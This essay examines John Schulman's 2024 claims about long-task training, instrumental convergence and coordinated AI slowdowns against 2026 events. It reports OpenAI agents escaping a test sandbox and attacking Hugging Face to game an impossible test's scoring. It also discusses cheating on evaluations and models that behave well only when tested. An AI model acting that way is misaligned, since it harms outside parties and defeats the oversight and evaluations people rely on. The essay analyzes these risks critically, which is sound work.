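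In its November update, METR tested something close to taste by asking models to design new evaluations for its own researchers. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But RL is less useful here, because nobody can automatically check whether a research idea was good, and finding out may take months.

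Schulman also argued that an agent can't do a long task without learning something along the way. Longer contexts have helped a lot with this kind of memory, as he predicted. But METR compares an agent with a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace eight hours of work by somebody who has been at the company for years. Schulman and Patel were mostly talking about the knowledge such a person accumulates.

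### Whether a coding task gives a model reason to seek power

Patel asked whether this kind of training made sense at all, given that it might suddenly produce something dangerous. Schulman replied that models in 2024 were too incoherent to be scary, and that the existing method, RLHF, "does feel very safe" because, as he had told Manke, it only taught models to write a message that people would approve of.

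Schulman saw that long tasks were different, because a model that takes many actions with tools might do "a lot of wacky things" on the way to its result. But he didn't think it would necessarily have an incentive to do anything except produce a very good output at the end.

This brought him to instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to seek resources and power. An agent will usually do better at its goal if it has more money and computers and nobody switches it off. Schulman found it hard to imagine why a model asked to code an app would first want to take over the world, but he conceded that a task like "make money" might lead to nefarious behavior.

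Mowshowitz found this answer worrying. He thought Schulman was too quick to dismiss the possibility that an AI with a limited task would act outside the scope its user intended, and that the wacky things might themselves be the danger. He credited Schulman with understanding the basic idea and admitting that people were likely to give the sort of command that causes trouble.

Schulman has a decent case, because a coding task has an end, and for nearly all such tasks writing the code is far easier than acquiring power first. He also restricted the claim to "fairly well specified tasks", and said developers should run many tests for misbehavior if long-task training started to work really well.

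In July 2026 OpenAI had agents take a cybersecurity test, a narrow task with an automatic score. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

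This finding fits Mowshowitz's objection fairly well. Schulman was roughly right about what such agents would be after, but much too comfortable about what they might do to get it. The agents had a limited task, and they broke into another company's systems because it looked useful for getting a passing score, which is the kind of behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. Nothing in the finding suggests that they wanted power for its own sake or had any ambition beyond the test. It was also a hacking test, so attacking computers was a much smaller leap than it would be for an agent building an app.

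Schulman's claim also depends heavily on his condition that the task be well specified. OpenAI's test looked well specified, but the intended solution was impossible, so cheating was the only way to get the score. Developers who train on thousands of automatically graded tasks are bound to include some broken ones.

Cheating on a smaller scale is enough of a problem that METR checks for it, with software and then with human reviewers, before calculating a model's time horizon. An agent can cheat on a test without seeking power more widely. But an agent that cheated in only one run out of a hundred would still cheat 10,000 times in a million runs. Schulman had told Patel that developers would need to make sure their training gave a model no reason to turn against them, and that this "doesn't seem like the hardest thing to do", but two years later OpenAI hadn't managed to stop its own agents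 from trying to cheat on a test.

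## The claim that developers might have to slow down together

Schulman first told Patel that if AGI came early, OpenAI might want to slow training and deployment "a little bit" on its own until it was pretty sure it could handle the system safely. If it did train a smarter model, it could train it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

Rivals with similar systems could go ahead even if OpenAI waited. Schulman called for coordination right after his remark about two or three years, so his proposal covers AGI arriving in 2026 or 2027 as well as the surprise arrival in 2025 that Patel had asked him to imagine. The larger developers would probably need to agree on reasonable limits. Otherwise each would keep trying to stay ahead and might compromise on safety to do it. Schulman said they could pause further training, pause deployment, or avoid certain types of training that might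 be riskier.

He didn't tell Patel which types he meant, but he had given an example five months earlier. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) mentioned long-horizon RL as possibly dangerous training that developers could avoid. He expected the same training to make models much more useful. A company that avoided it in 2024 would probably have missed much of the later progress in coding agents, a far bigger sacrifice than slowing down "a little bit".

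### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

The problem is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

Suppose two companies each get 3 points a month if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single month, a company gets more points by racing. But if the game continues, each company can threaten to race forever once the other breaks the deal. Keeping the deal is then worthwhile as long as a point next month is worth at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or half, as much as a point this month. With AGI, racing alone might bring vastly more than 5 points, which pushes that threshold toward 1. A company with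 a big enough lead might not have to fear retaliation at all.

The threat also fails if nobody can tell who is cheating. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, addressed this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Evaluators can reveal a breach, but they don't reduce what a company gains by breaking the deal. Schulman had no solution to that either, and told Patel he wasn't sure how the companies would keep such an agreement going for long.

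### What a pause would wait for

Patel kept asking what the companies would be waiting for, even after Schulman admitted he had no good answer. Schulman thought the companies would be in an okay position if they could agree at all. In the good outcome he described, they would solve the technical problems of alignment well enough to deploy very smart AIs that carried out people's wishes, while preventing catastrophic misuse. When Patel asked what evidence would prove they had got that far, Schulman mostly explained how he hoped to avoid the situation.

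Amodei had the same doubt about earlier proposals for a pause, which he thought made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack computers coherently, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough to show what goes wrong. Amodei believed that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

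This is a good answer to what the companies would do during a slowdown, but not to how they would know when they had done enough. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind came closer to answering that in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dotiwalla wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Until they can, he wants them to have the option of slowing down together. This condition is clear but extremely hard to meet, because a model that behaves well only during tests looks the same in those tests as one that always behaves well.

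Mowshowitz's old complaint that Schulman imagined far too little slowing down is strongest here, because without knowing what would make AGI safe, nobody can know that a small delay would be enough. In Schulman's defense, he wanted the slowdown to last until OpenAI was "pretty sure", which could take years, and Mowshowitz did not know of a better plan.

### The gradual path Schulman preferred

Schulman hoped the companies would never have to lock everything down. If they kept holding back stronger models, the eventual release would be a huge, sudden change. He preferred that they keep releasing models a little better than the last, while making sure safety and alignment improved in step with capability. If things began to look scary, they could slow down. The advantage of small steps is that a new failure would show up in a model only slightly more dangerous than the one before it.

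He suggested stronger safeguards for a sudden jump. Developers would test the model in simulated deployments and have people attack it, under conditions much more likely to cause a failure than real use. After release, they would monitor for signs of trouble, perhaps with something watching over the AIs. He wanted several layers of defense: a model that behaved very well, strong resistance to misuse, and monitoring.

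The value of the layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each of three layers misses one dangerous failure in ten, and the misses are independent, all three together miss one in a thousand. If all three miss the same failures, together they still miss one in ten. The fixes could then fail all at once, as Mowshowitz feared.

Developers have kept releasing models. But in a comment collected in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that new models every couple of weeks would significantly raise the stakes. Carroll also worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up. If Carroll is right, the industry has the frequent releases Schulman wanted without the matching progress on safety.

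Gradual release also doesn't reduce the risk from models that a company hasn't released. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a locked testing environment during an internal test. Schulman had said that being careful might involve proper sandboxing. The commenter who objected to his repeated use of "maybe" was right about sandboxing, because a developer can't safely run a test designed to provoke failures without a working sandbox.

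### Companies run without people

Schulman hoped that people would stay in charge of a company's important decisions, but Patel doubted that this would last under competition. He brought up Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the whole.

If human decisions take up a tenth of a company's working time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the company speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10), or about 5.3. A rival that also hands the decisions to AI speeds up by the full factor of ten. Patel expected companies that kept people in the loop to lose to those that didn't, and he expected the same to happen between countries.

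If that happened, Schulman said, there would obviously have to be regulation against running a whole company without people. Patel objected that governments would have to define the important decisions and monitor every firm, and asked what would happen if China refused. Schulman thought either every country or all the companies providing the models would have to agree.

An agreement among providers sounds more practical, since there are far fewer of them. One way to do it is what Schulman called a leash in his 2023 talk. The model would ask for human approval before doing anything consequential, so inspectors wouldn't have to visit every company. But a provider that sold a model without the leash would attract the customers who most wanted to move fast. Schulman warned in the same talk that economic incentives to give AIs more power over decisions would be strong even if alignment worked.

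Schulman also told Patel that firms run by AI might do better most of the time but occasionally fail badly. For example, a company might earn 10% more a year without its people, but have a 5% chance each year of a disaster that costs three years' profit. The expected loss is 15% of a year's profit, which is more than the gain, so the owners should keep the people. He thought making people accountable for such failures would change the incentives "a bit".

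Liability would probably help a bit, but it can't make a company pay for a disaster that costs more than everything the company owns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but not sufficient on its own, and Amodei wants regulation as well.

### How many developers would have to agree

Schulman was hopeful about coordination because few organizations could train the largest models. Training them took a lot of capital and had many complex parts, so people weren't going to recreate it at home. Near the end of the interview, he somewhat weakened this argument. Patel asked whether skill at post-training protected a company from competitors. Schulman said it did to some extent, but that a smaller company could train its own model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) or have the stronger model judge its answers. He expected some smaller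 players to do this and said it "catches you up to a large extent".

Schulman thought the bigger companies probably weren't distilling competitors' models, because it broke the terms of service and would hurt their pride. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Alibaba is a large, established company. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation that summer.

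An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation affects which of Schulman's limits would work. If American companies stopped training but went on selling access to their best models, Chinese companies could use distillation to catch up and then continue on their own. If the Americans stopped deploying stronger models, Chinese companies would have nothing new to distill, though they could still make progress by other means.

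*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead suggests how long American companies could hold back by themselves. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, but a full stop of that length would use up the whole lead, and he has ruled out letting authoritarian states get there first. He therefore wants to slow down without stopping, negotiate with China, and keep the export controls.

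Schulman's premise that the number of developers is "relatively small" still holds fairly well for the very strongest models. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement could begin with just the US and China, according to Mowshowitz. But the group extends beyond a handful of friendly American companies, and developers in second place have less reason than the leaders to accept a limit.

### The letter that Schulman signed

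On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing this kind of development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

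The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, 867 of them under their own names, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison. akrolsmir's copy of the list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Schulman's name is at the top. Leike signed, and so did Sutskever, according to Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously missing. He also quoted a rough count by Andrew Trask that put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

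Schulman commented that he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" as automated research speeds up progress. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. That matters in a race because a company willing to slow down has no reason to try until it believes its rivals might too.

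He added that he would like AI companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government gets involved. According to daily.dev, his December 2025 interview with Cursor had also covered the challenges of coordinating between major labs. His position in 2026 is close to what he told Patel, but his stated reason is now automated research rather than the arrival of AGI.

Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, since the law generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Designing a slowdown mechanism together is presumably easier to defend in court than using it. Schulman didn't mention antitrust to Patel. Amodei expects some useful kinds of coordination to need government support.

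Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter understated the danger. He objected to the phrase "may need", much as the commenter in 2024 had objected to "maybe". He also doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain AI that was improving itself. Mowshowitz replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people with different views of the risk could sign it. That's a good defense of a letter meant to create common knowledge, but members of an actual agreement would have to know what they had promised.

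### Delays by one company

Two companies have since held back training on their own. Altman said, according to Axios, that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

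Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The two figures are compatible because a delay to one project could delay the whole field by much less. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and its rivals could go on training.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how little this was. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

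Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require longer waits, which Parekh (2026, in *AI*), citing Reuters, puts at 60 to 90 days. Six of those would take about 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

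These are examples of what Schulman said OpenAI might do alone if AGI came early, rather than of the agreement he thought would be necessary once several companies had similar systems. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Attempts at limits for everyone

Governments and companies have made more progress on monitoring each other than on setting limits. Amodei welcomed a US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that recommends measures similar to his embedded evaluators. In his November essay, he proposed legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself and create a way to govern the overall pace.

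In early September, about a week before his first essay, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to adopt a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. This is very close to Schulman's proposal, and the lawmakers have the power to legislate, though only in their own states.

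Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's first plan. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A limit that slows everyone equally would tend to preserve the leader's position. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to write the limit, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

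The nearest thing to a joint agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so a signer can keep every promise without slowing down.
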